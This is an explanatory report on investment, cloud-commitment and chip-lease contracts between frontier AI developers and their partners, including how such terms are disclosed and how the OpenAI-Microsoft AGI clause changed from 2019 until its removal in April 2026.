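# Investment and partnership contracts as instruments of frontier AI safety governance

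## What are these contracts, and how could a clause in one affect safety?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. This work is expensive. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and still spent 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue on them in the first half of 2026. To pay for growth on this scale, developers sign contracts with investors and with compute partners, the companies that supply their chips, data centres or cloud capacity and often invest in them too.

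Most of the text in these contracts concerns prices, delivery dates and ownership. A few terms could affect safety, meaning here whether a developer releases a model before it has finished testing it, trains a system it cannot yet control, or neglects security to save time. For example, until April 2026, OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft contained an "AGI clause" that would have ended some of Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that does most economically valuable mental work as well as a person. Unlike a law, such a term binds only the companies that signed it, and they can usually agree to change it.

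### What each side gets

In an equity purchase, an investor pays cash for new shares in a company, which never has to repay the money. The shares' value depends on the company's value, and they normally carry a vote. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and eventually committed $13 billion in total, according to testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reported by GeekWire. By October 2025 Microsoft's stake was 27%, worth about $135 billion by Fortune's estimate (2025).

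Shares come in classes with different rights. Holders of preferred shares usually get paid ahead of ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or closes. Holders of non-voting shares have a claim on the company's value but can't vote on directors or company decisions. Google bought about $10 billion of preferred, non-voting shares from Anthropic under a March 2026 agreement. Large partners can bargain over such terms, but members of the public who bought into Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 had to take the shares as offered. The listing raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

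A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. The lender keeps a creditor's claim if the company does badly and becomes an owner if it does well, while the borrower gets cash without first having to settle what the company is worth. Zinner found that Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free Anthropic notes that should have become shares but remain loans, because converting them would have taken Amazon past a 12% limit on its ownership. When the notes fall due, Amazon can recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under other agreements.

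An intellectual property (IP) licence is permission to use what another company owns, here its models and the technology behind them. It lets a partner build products on a developer's models without owning the developer. Under an amendment of 27 April 2026, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is now non-exclusive, so OpenAI may grant similar rights to others (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI also pays Microsoft a percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total limit (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

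A cloud commitment is a promise to buy a minimum amount of computing over several years. The supplier can build data centres knowing that a customer has agreed to pay for them, and the developer gets capacity that it might not find at short notice. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it leaves the capacity idle. If its spending with Google or Amazon falls short, it must make up the difference, with some exceptions. It can leave any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. OpenAI announced with its October 2025 restructuring that it had committed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

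Some large headline figures are much less binding than this. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, part of Musk's SpaceX, allow for up to $120.5 billion in spending. Their fixed periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Earlier in 2026, the investment firm InterCapital put the maximum at $45 billion, with the same 90-day notice period.

Under a chip lease, the developer rents the hardware itself. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of capacity on tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google develops with the chip company Broadcom, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Broadcom has also agreed to finance part of the rent by accepting up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic instead of cash, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest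 on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. This makes Broadcom a lender to Anthropic, and the debt can be converted into Anthropic shares.

### Why the same companies appear on every side

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own part of Anthropic and sell it computing power. They also offer Claude to their cloud customers, use it in their products, and develop competing models. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that Anthropic pays cloud companies a fee on nearly half of its sales.

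Part of the explanation is hardware. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) noted in a January 2025 report on AI partnerships that Amazon, Google and Microsoft did not sell the AI chips they designed, so developers that wanted to use them had to become cloud customers. The suppliers had reasons to want developers too. GeekWire reported that when Microsoft's executives asked their board to approve the first OpenAI investment in 2019, the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, argued that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", a customer demanding enough to show Microsoft what it had to build. Google already had such a workload in-house.

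An investor's money can then return to it as revenue. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud within ten years. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* compared the arrangement to Amazon's $50 billion deal with OpenAI two months earlier. Amazon also profits from its stake in Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026.

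All this makes it harder to rely on a partner as a safety check. A company that earns from a developer's growth in several ways loses money if it slows the developer down, while one that sells a competing model may want to slow it down for reasons unrelated to safety. According to KSL, for example, Anthropic has warned investors that Broadcom's position as both supplier and financier creates "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing power.

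### Companies, promises and permissions

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company materially affects. These duties come from company law and the corporate charter and leave directors a good deal of judgement, whereas a contract can require or forbid something specific.

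A covenant is a promise in a financing contract to do or not do something while the contract lasts. Investors also protect themselves by paying in instalments, or tranches. Each tranche may depend on a funding condition, which is an event that must happen before the investor has to pay. For example, Amazon paid Anthropic $5 billion at the start of their April 2026 agreement, and Zinner reports that up to $15 billion more becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

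An approval right, also called a veto or protective provision, is a contractual right to refuse consent to a named decision, such as a merger. Nobody can outvote the holder, so an investor with an approval right over mergers can stop any merger, even with only 5% of the votes. The partnerships that the FTC studied gave the cloud companies "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" alongside their equity and revenue shares.

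### Four routes from a clause to a decision

Suppose a developer has not finished safety tests on a new model, and a competitor is about to launch. A contract term could change what the developer does next in four ways.

A clause could affect safety by changing what people earn. For example, an investor might put in $1 billion under a clause that caps returns at ten times the investment. Once the investor has received $10 billion, they would earn nothing more from a risky launch that doubles the company's value, so they would have less reason to press for it. OpenAI adopted a "capped profit" structure of this general kind before Microsoft's first investment.

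A clause could give a partner the right to veto certain decisions. If the contract required the partner's approval to release a new model, the partner could hold back the launch, but only if it were willing to refuse.

A clause could end a commercial partner's rights when the developer reaches a specified capability, as the AGI clause would have done. The partner would then have no claim on the most powerful systems, and would gain less from speeding up their development or deciding how the developer uses them.

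A clause could also control the supply of money or compute. An investor may withhold a tranche of funding, and a cloud company may withdraw capacity. This looks like the most forceful of the four, since a model cannot run without chips, if the supplier has a contractual right to stop and the developer cannot quickly buy elsewhere.

Each route can also make a developer less cautious. For example, a tranche of funding gives the developer a reason to take a safety evaluation seriously if payment depends on passing it, but a reason to launch if payment depends on sales.

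### Trigger, decider, remedy, waiver

To work out what a clause would do in practice, it helps to ask what sets it off (the trigger), who decides whether that has happened (the decider), what follows (the remedy) and who may set it aside (the waiver). An ordinary bank loan, with invented numbers, shows how the answers fit together.

A haulage firm borrows $10 million at 6% interest and promises to keep its debt at or below three times its annual earnings. It earns $4 million, so the ratio is 2.5. Then it loses a large customer, earnings drop to $3 million, and the ratio rises to 3.33.

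- **Trigger:** the ratio is above 3.0 at the end of a quarter. Anyone with the accounts can do the sum.
- **Decider:** the firm's finance director calculates the ratio and signs a certificate. If the bank disagrees, an outside accountant settles the figure.
- **Remedy:** the interest rate goes up to 8%, which costs the firm another $200,000 a year. The firm has 30 days to repair the breach, for instance by repaying $1 million, which would bring the debt to $9 million and the ratio to exactly 3.0. After that the bank may demand the whole loan back.
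- **Waiver:** the bank alone can excuse the breach, and does so in writing for a fee of $50,000.

Changing even one answer may make the covenant nearly worthless. If the firm promised only to "manage the business prudently", the two sides could argue for years over whether it had broken that promise. If the finance director's calculation of the ratio were final, the bank would depend on the honesty of the person with most to lose. A $500 penalty would be too small to deter a breach.

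The comparison with safety fits less well for waivers. The bank can safely be allowed to excuse a breach because its own money is at risk. But the people a dangerous AI model might harm are mostly not parties to the developer's contracts, so a partner that waives a safety term may be giving up someone else's protection.

Anthropic's contracts contain financial terms much like the haulier's. Broadcom's notes carry 9% interest if Anthropic issues them in normal conditions and 13% if it does so during a "Breach Period", Rijo reports. On $1 billion of notes, the higher rate adds $40 million in a year before compounding. Certain payment or performance defaults could also make much of the lease debt due at once, according to KSL. Waivers matter too, since Amazon can waive its own 12% ownership limit. A projection in Anthropic's November filing put Amazon at 14.7% after the listing, according to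 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Either Amazon has waived the limit or the two percentages measure different things.

### The main deals

The sums in these deals include cash already paid, upper limits and minimum purchases, so their total is meaningless. Press reports and Anthropic's later filing also differ on how much Amazon and Google might still invest.

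| Parties | Date | Sum | Clause of interest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | From July 2019 | $1bn at first; $13bn committed in all | AGI clause, capped returns, approval rights | GeekWire |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | October 2025 | 27% stake worth about $135bn; $250bn of Azure purchases | Independent panel to verify AGI | Fortune; OpenAI |
| Amazon and OpenAI | February 2026 | $50bn investment; about $100bn of cloud spending | Investment paired with a cloud commitment | The Next Web |
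| Microsoft and OpenAI | April 2026 | Revenue share to 2030, with a total limit | AGI clause removed; licence non-exclusive | Directions on Microsoft |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | November 2025 | Up to $5bn invested; $30bn of Azure purchases | Minimum spending, now $44.9bn | The Next Web; Sean |
| Google and Anthropic | March 2026 | About $10bn paid; up to $20bn more ($30bn in press reports) | Revenue targets; non-voting shares | Zinner; Nolan |
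| Broadcom and Anthropic | March 2026 | Up to $42bn of notes towards chip rent | Higher interest after a breach | Rijo |
| Amazon and Anthropic | April 2026 | $5bn paid; up to $15bn more ($20bn in press reports) | Tranches that depend on computing capacity | Zinner; The Next Web |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | From May 2026 | Up to $120.5bn | Exit for either side on 90 days' notice | Zinner; InterCapital |

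## How do outsiders learn what the contracts say?

Companies rarely publish their investment and cloud contracts unless securities law requires it, and they usually have commercial reasons to keep prices and conditions private. Outsiders have learned about the deals in the table above from legal filings, a lawsuit, a government study, announcements and leaks, which vary widely in reliability.

### Kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest

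1. Contract text filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American securities markets. Readers can check the exact words for themselves. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to the registration statement it filed on 26 October 2026, including its agreement with Broadcom on the notes that pay its chip rent. Rijo could therefore quote the sentence that bars Anthropic from ever drawing the money as cash.

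2. Sworn testimony and trial exhibits. A witness who lies under oath commits a crime, and the other side's lawyers get to ask questions. The $13 billion figure for Microsoft's total commitment to OpenAI comes from testimony in Musk's lawsuit. Each side picks the evidence that helps it, though, and people may misremember a negotiation from years ago. The evidence keeps its value whatever the verdict.

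3. Official inquiries. An agency with legal powers can read contracts that no investor or journalist has seen, but it may be free to publish only part of what it learns. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the main example.

4. Company summaries. On the day Amazon announced its investment in OpenAI, Microsoft and OpenAI put out a joint statement that such collaborations "were always contemplated under our agreements", according to GeekWire. A listed company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors, so an outright falsehood is unlikely. But the statement came with no clause that a reader could check.

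5. Press leaks. A reporter may have read the contract, or may only have spoken to someone with a motive to describe it selectively. Outsiders learned in this way of a profit-based definition of AGI in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and of a $92 billion cap on Microsoft's profits from OpenAI. Even FTC staff, who had ordered the companies to hand over their agreements, could publicly describe the cap only as "reportedly" in force.

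6. A party's own posts. In June 2026 OpenAI posted on its website that it had confidentially submitted a registration statement, the document a company needs before it can sell shares to the public. OpenAI expected the news to leak, CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports. The post established that the document existed, but readers learned nothing about the contracts it might describe.

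This order applies to questions about what the companies promised. An internal email or a witness may be more useful than the contract for learning whether anybody used a right. A leaked contract would also be better evidence than a press release about it, if the reporter could show that the copy was genuine.

### Which contracts a company has to file

Under SEC (2023) rules, a company that sells securities to the public must file every material contract it made outside the ordinary course of business and has not finished performing. In securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company filing for the first time must also include material contracts of this kind from the previous two years, even if it has finished performing them.

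A private developer does not have to file its contracts until it seeks a stock market listing. Before then, they become public only if a listed partner files them, and the partner has to do so only if they are material to its own business. A $1 billion contract could decide whether a young developer survives and still be a minor item for Microsoft.

The rules also exempt most contracts that ordinarily accompany the company's kind of business, with exceptions such as a contract on which the business substantially depends. Anthropic's exhibits seem to leave out some important agreements. Rijo lists a chip lease and five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google among the exhibits, but no cloud service agreement with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If that list is complete, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own description of the cloud terms. Any right of a supplier to suspend service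 would probably be in the missing agreements.

### What the brackets mean

A company that files a contract can still leave out some terms. Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K, a set of SEC disclosure rules, allows this if the missing information is not material and the company "customarily and actually" treats it as private or confidential. The company must mark the omissions in its index of exhibits, put a prominent notice on the contract's first page, and insert brackets wherever words are missing. In Anthropic's exhibits, each omission appears as `[***]`.

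Amendments in 2019 and 2020 let companies redact contract terms without the SEC's advance approval. Before March 2019, they mostly had to apply for permission, as the SEC's *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2* explains. According to the law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2020), the 2020 amendment also removed a requirement concerning competitive harm, after the Supreme Court had rejected a similar test in a case about government records.

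SEC staff can still ask for the full contract and the company's reasons for the cuts, and can make the company restore words it had no good reason to remove. The law firm Skadden (2024) expects these inquiries to focus on the same two conditions. Staff then return or destroy the full copy if the company has followed the right procedure, so the public doesn't learn what the missing words say when the company successfully defends its cuts.

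A reader who sees the brackets therefore knows that the company removed something there and considers it both private and unimportant to investors. The surrounding sentence often shows what kind of term was removed. The brackets are not evidence that SEC staff reviewed the redaction or agreed with it.

Whether a clause matters to investors is also a poor guide to whether it matters for safety. Suppose a contract let a cloud company inspect a developer's safety tests before each release. If the clause involved no money, the developer could argue that it was immaterial. The public exhibits don't show that Anthropic has hidden such a clause, but readers can't rule it out because parts of the text are redacted.

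Many of the known redactions cover numbers and triggering conditions. Rijo found that Anthropic had withheld the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the units of computing capacity tied to Amazon's, the price of each chip pod and several prices at which debt converts into shares. A reader can see that some of Google's money depends on Anthropic's revenue, but can't judge whether the targets are easy to meet or would push Anthropic to sell as fast as possible. The redactions in Amazon's contract with OpenAI include the milestone that could oblige Amazon to invest a further $35 billion.

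Brackets show where text has been redacted from a filed contract, but a whole agreement can also be missing from the filings. Amazon's commitment also ends if a separate collaboration agreement with OpenAI ends. GeekWire found that the public filings mention this agreement but do not include it, so outsiders don't know how either company could end it.

### What the FTC found

The FTC study is the broadest official review of these partnerships so far. It covered Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and the deals that Amazon and Google each had with Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion of investment. In January 2024 the FTC sent compulsory orders to all five companies under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information even when it is not pursuing a particular violation. The agency asked for every agreement, including term sheets and side letters, and for documents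 on each partner's influence over the other. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and staff published their findings in January 2025.

To protect trade secrets, staff combined or anonymised much of what they had read. Many findings concern "at least one" unnamed partnership, and parts of the published text are blacked out.

FTC staff found that executives at the cloud company could advise the developer in at least one partnership, and that at least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Staff also found a right to give input, but its subject is hidden in the public version. According to staff, partners had used these rights to varying degrees, and the rights differed in how much they could affect a developer's daily work. Advance notice is much weaker than an approval right, since a partner that learns of a launch beforehand can object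 but can't necessarily stop it.

Several partnerships limited what the developer could offer to other cloud companies. OpenAI publicly named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019. At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as current as those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model on its own service first. Such a term might hinder a cautious launch, because a developer that wanted to start on its own service, where it could monitor use closely, might need the partner's agreement.

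The study also covered promises to buy computing. According to press reports that staff collected, Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. One cloud company had said publicly that its investment and the developer's cloud spending were separate and negotiated by different teams. But internal documents that staff read suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one cloud company had listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. This illustrates why an inquiry with access to documents ranks above a company's own account as a source.

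The cloud companies got a lot of information in return for their investments. Several could use some of the developers' core technology, and documents showed that cloud companies had access to model specifications and to development and testing methods. At least one received the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. One company called engineers placed inside its partner "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. Another looked at weekly trends in its partner's revenue.

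Such access could help with safety, because a partner that sees how a developer tests its models might notice poor testing long before an outsider could. But the agency asked about competition, influence and exclusive rights, and its study mentions safety only in passing. Staff quoted a company spokesperson's remark, made after Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, about regular meetings with stakeholders to strengthen collaboration on safety and security.

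The agency may nevertheless hold relevant evidence. In its orders, it asked about the partners' involvement in decisions to launch or discontinue products, so the answers could show whether a cloud company ever pressed for a faster or slower release. The published findings describe no such case. They are also dated, because the companies have renegotiated or greatly enlarged all three partnerships since September 2024.

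### How long disclosure takes

The wait between signing and disclosure has ranged from days to years.

| Term | Agreed | Made public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's commitment to invest up to $35bn more in OpenAI | February 2026 | February 2026, with key terms blacked out | Days at most |
| Interest on Broadcom's notes, including the higher rate after a breach | Effective 31 March 2026 | 26 October 2026 | 209 days |
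| Revenue targets as a condition of Google's funding for Anthropic | March 2026 | 26 October 2026, without the figures | About seven months |
| Nature of Microsoft's ownership interest in OpenAI | From July 2019 | FTC staff knew of no disclosure by January 2025 | More than five years |

The dates given for Anthropic's contracts are when the text was filed, often after news of the deal. For instance, Amazon and Anthropic announced their April 2026 agreement immediately, but Anthropic did not file the text of the contract for Amazon's funding until October.

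Much of the difference comes from who was listed on a stock exchange. Amazon was already listed when it signed with OpenAI, and it filed the investment terms almost immediately. Anthropic had no duty to disclose its terms until it sought a listing, and then the terms of several large deals came out on one day. By then Amazon and Google had paid their first instalments, so outsiders who thought the funding conditions rewarded haste would have been objecting to contracts already in operation.

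### OpenAI's registration statement

OpenAI's own filing could fill many of the remaining gaps, but it was still not public in November 2026. OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had submitted the filing confidentially and had not decided when to list. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that in September Altman, the company's chief executive, ruled out a 2026 listing and called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given events in AI safety. On 18 November he repeated that OpenAI would list at some point but gave no timetable, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前夕 奥特曼重申OpenAI上市计划 此前曾因安全考量暂缓* (2026).

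Even a public filing might not include the older contracts. The two-year rule covers contracts made in the two years before a company's first filing. If OpenAI files publicly before October 2027, the rule would cover its October 2025 and April 2026 agreements with Microsoft, and OpenAI would have to file any that are material and outside the ordinary course of business. The 2019 contract is too old for that rule, so OpenAI would have to file it only if it is material and some part of it remains to be performed.

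## What did the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft do, and why was it dropped?

The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial of Musk's lawsuit, rather than through a stock market filing. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's board could declare that the company had built such a system, and Microsoft would then have no commercial rights to it. The companies rewrote these terms in 2023 and 2025 and dropped them in April 2026.

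### 2019: OpenAI's board decides

OpenAI (2019) set out the basic idea when it announced Microsoft's first $1 billion investment. Building a product would have covered its costs but changed its focus, so it planned instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the company could choose whether to license any given technology, and would refuse if a licence went against its mission. That freedom seems to have shrunk as the partnership grew. By 2025 Microsoft held exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's main remaining way to withhold a model from Microsoft was to declare AGI.

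The clause was to take effect when a system met a definition of AGI almost the same as the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, its public statement of principles. That definition is a poor trigger for a contract. *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a column in The Daily Star, points out that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define, and that it may be impossible to measure whether a system outperforms people at them until it is in use. The second problem is more serious for safety, because if OpenAI had to release a system to find out whether it was AGI, the clause would have taken effect after the riskiest decision, which is whether to release it.

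OpenAI also used more than one definition of AGI. In the 2019 announcement, it described AGI as a system that could master a field to world-expert level, and master more fields than any one person. A system that excelled at mathematics, law and chemistry but couldn't complete a week's work unsupervised might meet that definition but not the one in the contract.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI wrote in an earlier version of its web page about its structure, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, that "the board determines when we've attained AGI". The technology commentator M.G. Siegler writes that the board had to consult Microsoft first. This did not mean that it needed Microsoft's consent. Siegler calls the arrangement a huge conflict of interest, since OpenAI would have been ruling on a question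 in which it had a large stake.

According to OpenAI's page, Microsoft's IP licences and other commercial terms excluded AGI. After a declaration of AGI, Microsoft would have kept its rights to earlier technology and, as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, the hardware. The companies also planned an Azure platform that would "scale to AGI". A declaration would therefore have taken away Microsoft's permission to sell a system that was probably running in its own data centres.

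No special procedure for waiving the clause has come to light, so the two companies could presumably set it aside by agreement.

According to LawInc's *Ctrl+Musk+Delete*, Musk asked a court in 2024 to declare that OpenAI's GPT-4, released the year before, was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. Siegler thought this was a smart way to use the clause against the companies that had signed it, but he doubted that anyone really believed GPT-4 was a fully intelligent system. Musk dropped that suit. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) reports that he made the same claim about GPT-4 and two successors in later court filings. Microsoft's licence remained in force throughout.

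### 2023: a test based on profit

In December 2024, the technology news outlet The Information reported that an unpublished 2023 agreement contained a different test for AGI. Willison (2026) quotes the key passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under this test, OpenAI would reach AGI only once its systems had "the ability to generate" enough total profit to pay Microsoft and the other early investors their maximum returns. OpenAI had put those profits at about $100 billion in documents it gave to investors.

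Commentators have interpreted the profit test differently. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the test added to the older definition, so a system would have had to both outperform people at most valuable work and be able to earn the money. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* took the figure to mean profits OpenAI had actually made, probably in a single year. On that reading, the partnership would last "basically forever", because OpenAI had never made a profit and was heading for revenue of about $4 billion in 2024.

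The quoted wording is looser than Thurrott assumed, because it concerns total profits and the ability to make them. A system that could plausibly earn $20 billion a year for five years might meet the test based on a forecast, before OpenAI had made any of that profit. This would make the trigger easier to reach but also easier to dispute, since an auditor can't check a forecast the way they can check past profits. Fletcher and Khan also raise the difficulty of deciding what share of a company's profit an AI system has "generated".

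The $100 billion figure makes more sense as protection for investors. Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay the early investors the most they could ever claim. An investor might reasonably ask for that condition, but it has little to do with how dangerous a system is. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might never earn close to $100 billion, and a system that was very good at routine office work might earn that much without posing a comparable threat.

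OpenAI still made the decision under these terms, according to Fortune's 2025 account, but Microsoft could now point to a specific figure if it wanted to dispute that decision. It is less certain what access Microsoft would have lost. The Decoder also reports that, according to a source who spoke to The Information, Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. If that is accurate and had no exceptions, it would cover an AGI built by 2030, and the exclusion OpenAI advertised on its website would have applied only to later systems. The claim comes from one anonymous source, though, and is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own description.

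### October 2025: a panel checks the declaration

In September 2025 the companies signed a non-binding memorandum on new terms (Microsoft, 2025). The binding agreement followed on 28 October, as part of the deal in which Microsoft supported OpenAI's conversion of its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. It required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

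Fortune called this a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely based on one impressive model. The published terms gave the panel no role until OpenAI declared AGI, so the panel had no announced power to investigate if OpenAI built AGI without declaring it.

The panel's finding would have changed only some of Microsoft's rights. The table lists the terms that OpenAI (2025) published and takes the size of the revenue share from Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

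| Microsoft's right | If the panel verified AGI | If it never did |
|---|---|---|
| Research IP: confidential development methods, and models meant only for internal use or research | Ended | Ran through 2030 |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly about 20% | Ended, with payments spread over a longer period than before | Continued, with no announced end date |
| Exclusive IP rights, and exclusive hosting of OpenAI's API (the interface through which other software uses its models) | Ended | Continued, with no separate end date announced |
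| Licence to models and products, including those built after AGI | Ran through 2032 | Ran through 2032 |
| Model designs and weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning models | Kept | Kept |
| 27% stake in OpenAI | Kept | Kept |

The weights in the table are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them, along with the design and the code, can run the model. So after a verified declaration, Microsoft would have lost money, exclusivity and insight into OpenAI's methods, but kept its rights to the released models, however capable they were.

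In 2019, OpenAI promised that Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI, which was the part of the arrangement that looked most like a safeguard. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to include AGI in the licence. For safety purposes, that date seems more important than April 2026, when most commentary says the clause ended.

Unreleased systems kept some protection. Models that OpenAI intended only for its own use or for research counted as research IP, so Microsoft would have lost its claim to them once the panel verified AGI. OpenAI could then have studied a dangerous system internally without having to give Microsoft a copy. But OpenAI would first have had to claim publicly that it had reached AGI, and any system it turned into a product would have lost the protection.

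#### The compute thresholds

The October agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes this as a major change, because the earlier terms had barred Microsoft from doing so without OpenAI.

The one limit was that if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, its models would be "subject to compute thresholds" significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. TechRepublic reads the thresholds as ceilings. To use invented numbers, suppose leading developers trained on 100,000 chips and the contract set the ceiling at 500,000. On that reading, Microsoft could have used OpenAI's methods to train a model on 400,000 chips but not 600,000.

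A ceiling on hardware is easier to check than a definition of AGI because people can count chips. But a better training method might produce AGI with hardware well below the ceiling, and the ceiling did not cover models that Microsoft built without OpenAI's IP. It also applied only until a declaration of AGI, when concern about powerful systems would presumably be greatest. The companies did not publish the number or say what would happen if Microsoft exceeded it. The ceiling's most likely purpose was to stop Microsoft from overtaking OpenAI with OpenAI's own technology.

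#### "Appropriate safety guardrails"

The published terms mention safety only once, in stating that Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI came "with appropriate safety guardrails". This could mean that OpenAI may withhold a model until Microsoft agrees to certain protections, or merely that Microsoft will apply its usual content filters. The companies did not explain who decides what is appropriate, or what happens if the guardrails fail. The contract itself might define the phrase more precisely, but nothing published shows this.

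#### Did the panel ever exist?

There is no public evidence that the companies appointed anyone to the panel. After the October announcement, The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that they had not disclosed the panel's members, its criteria or the definition of AGI it would apply. Siegler asked who was on the panel, and Transformer found it unclear how verification would work. The companies' joint statements of February and April 2026 named no members either. The companies may have chosen experts privately, or agreed on a method for choosing them if OpenAI declared AGI, as many companies do with arbitrators. Either way, nobody outside the companies could judge whether the panel was independent.

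### February and April 2026: unchanged, then gone

In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the day of Amazon's investment, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. They didn't give the definition, which could have been the 2019 wording, the 2023 profit test or something they wrote in October 2025. They also confirmed that Microsoft still had its exclusive licence, which means no declaration of AGI had taken effect.

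Fifty-nine days later, the companies announced the amendment that made Microsoft's licence through 2032 non-exclusive and capped OpenAI's total payments to Microsoft. Those payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* puts that share at 20% of sales through Azure.

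The companies didn't mention AGI in the announcement. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and noted that The Verge had come to the same conclusion. The terms for the revenue share and the main licence are hard to read any other way. But the announcement doesn't mention research IP, the compute thresholds or the safety guardrails, so those terms may have ended or may continue under the October contract. If the research terms continue, the panel could in theory still have a small role.

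OpenAI and Microsoft have confirmed that revenue-sharing payments are capped, but not the size of the cap. Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* attributes the $38 billion figure to The Information, which cited one person familiar with the arrangement. Reuters said in a report carried by China Daily (2026) that it could not immediately verify the figure. If the rate is 20% and only new payments count towards the cap, OpenAI would reach $38 billion after earning $190 billion in revenue. It would get there sooner if earlier payments count too.

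### Why the companies dropped it

The immediate cause was a dispute about Amazon. The Decoder, again relying on The Information, reports that Microsoft thought OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud might breach their Azure contract. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then reportedly negotiated the changes in person. Microsoft had hinted that it might challenge the Amazon deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft. The amendment ended the dispute by letting OpenAI sell through any cloud. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that, in return, Microsoft no longer had to pay a share of its resale revenue.

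The AGI clause didn't cause that dispute, but it was an obvious thing to trade once the contract was reopened. OpenAI gave up the possibility of ending its payments by reaching AGI, in return for a cap and a fixed end date. Microsoft accepted those terms for a revenue share that previously had no announced limit, and no longer had to worry that an AGI declaration would end the payments. No published account of the negotiation confirms that the companies made this trade, but the contract terms are consistent with it.

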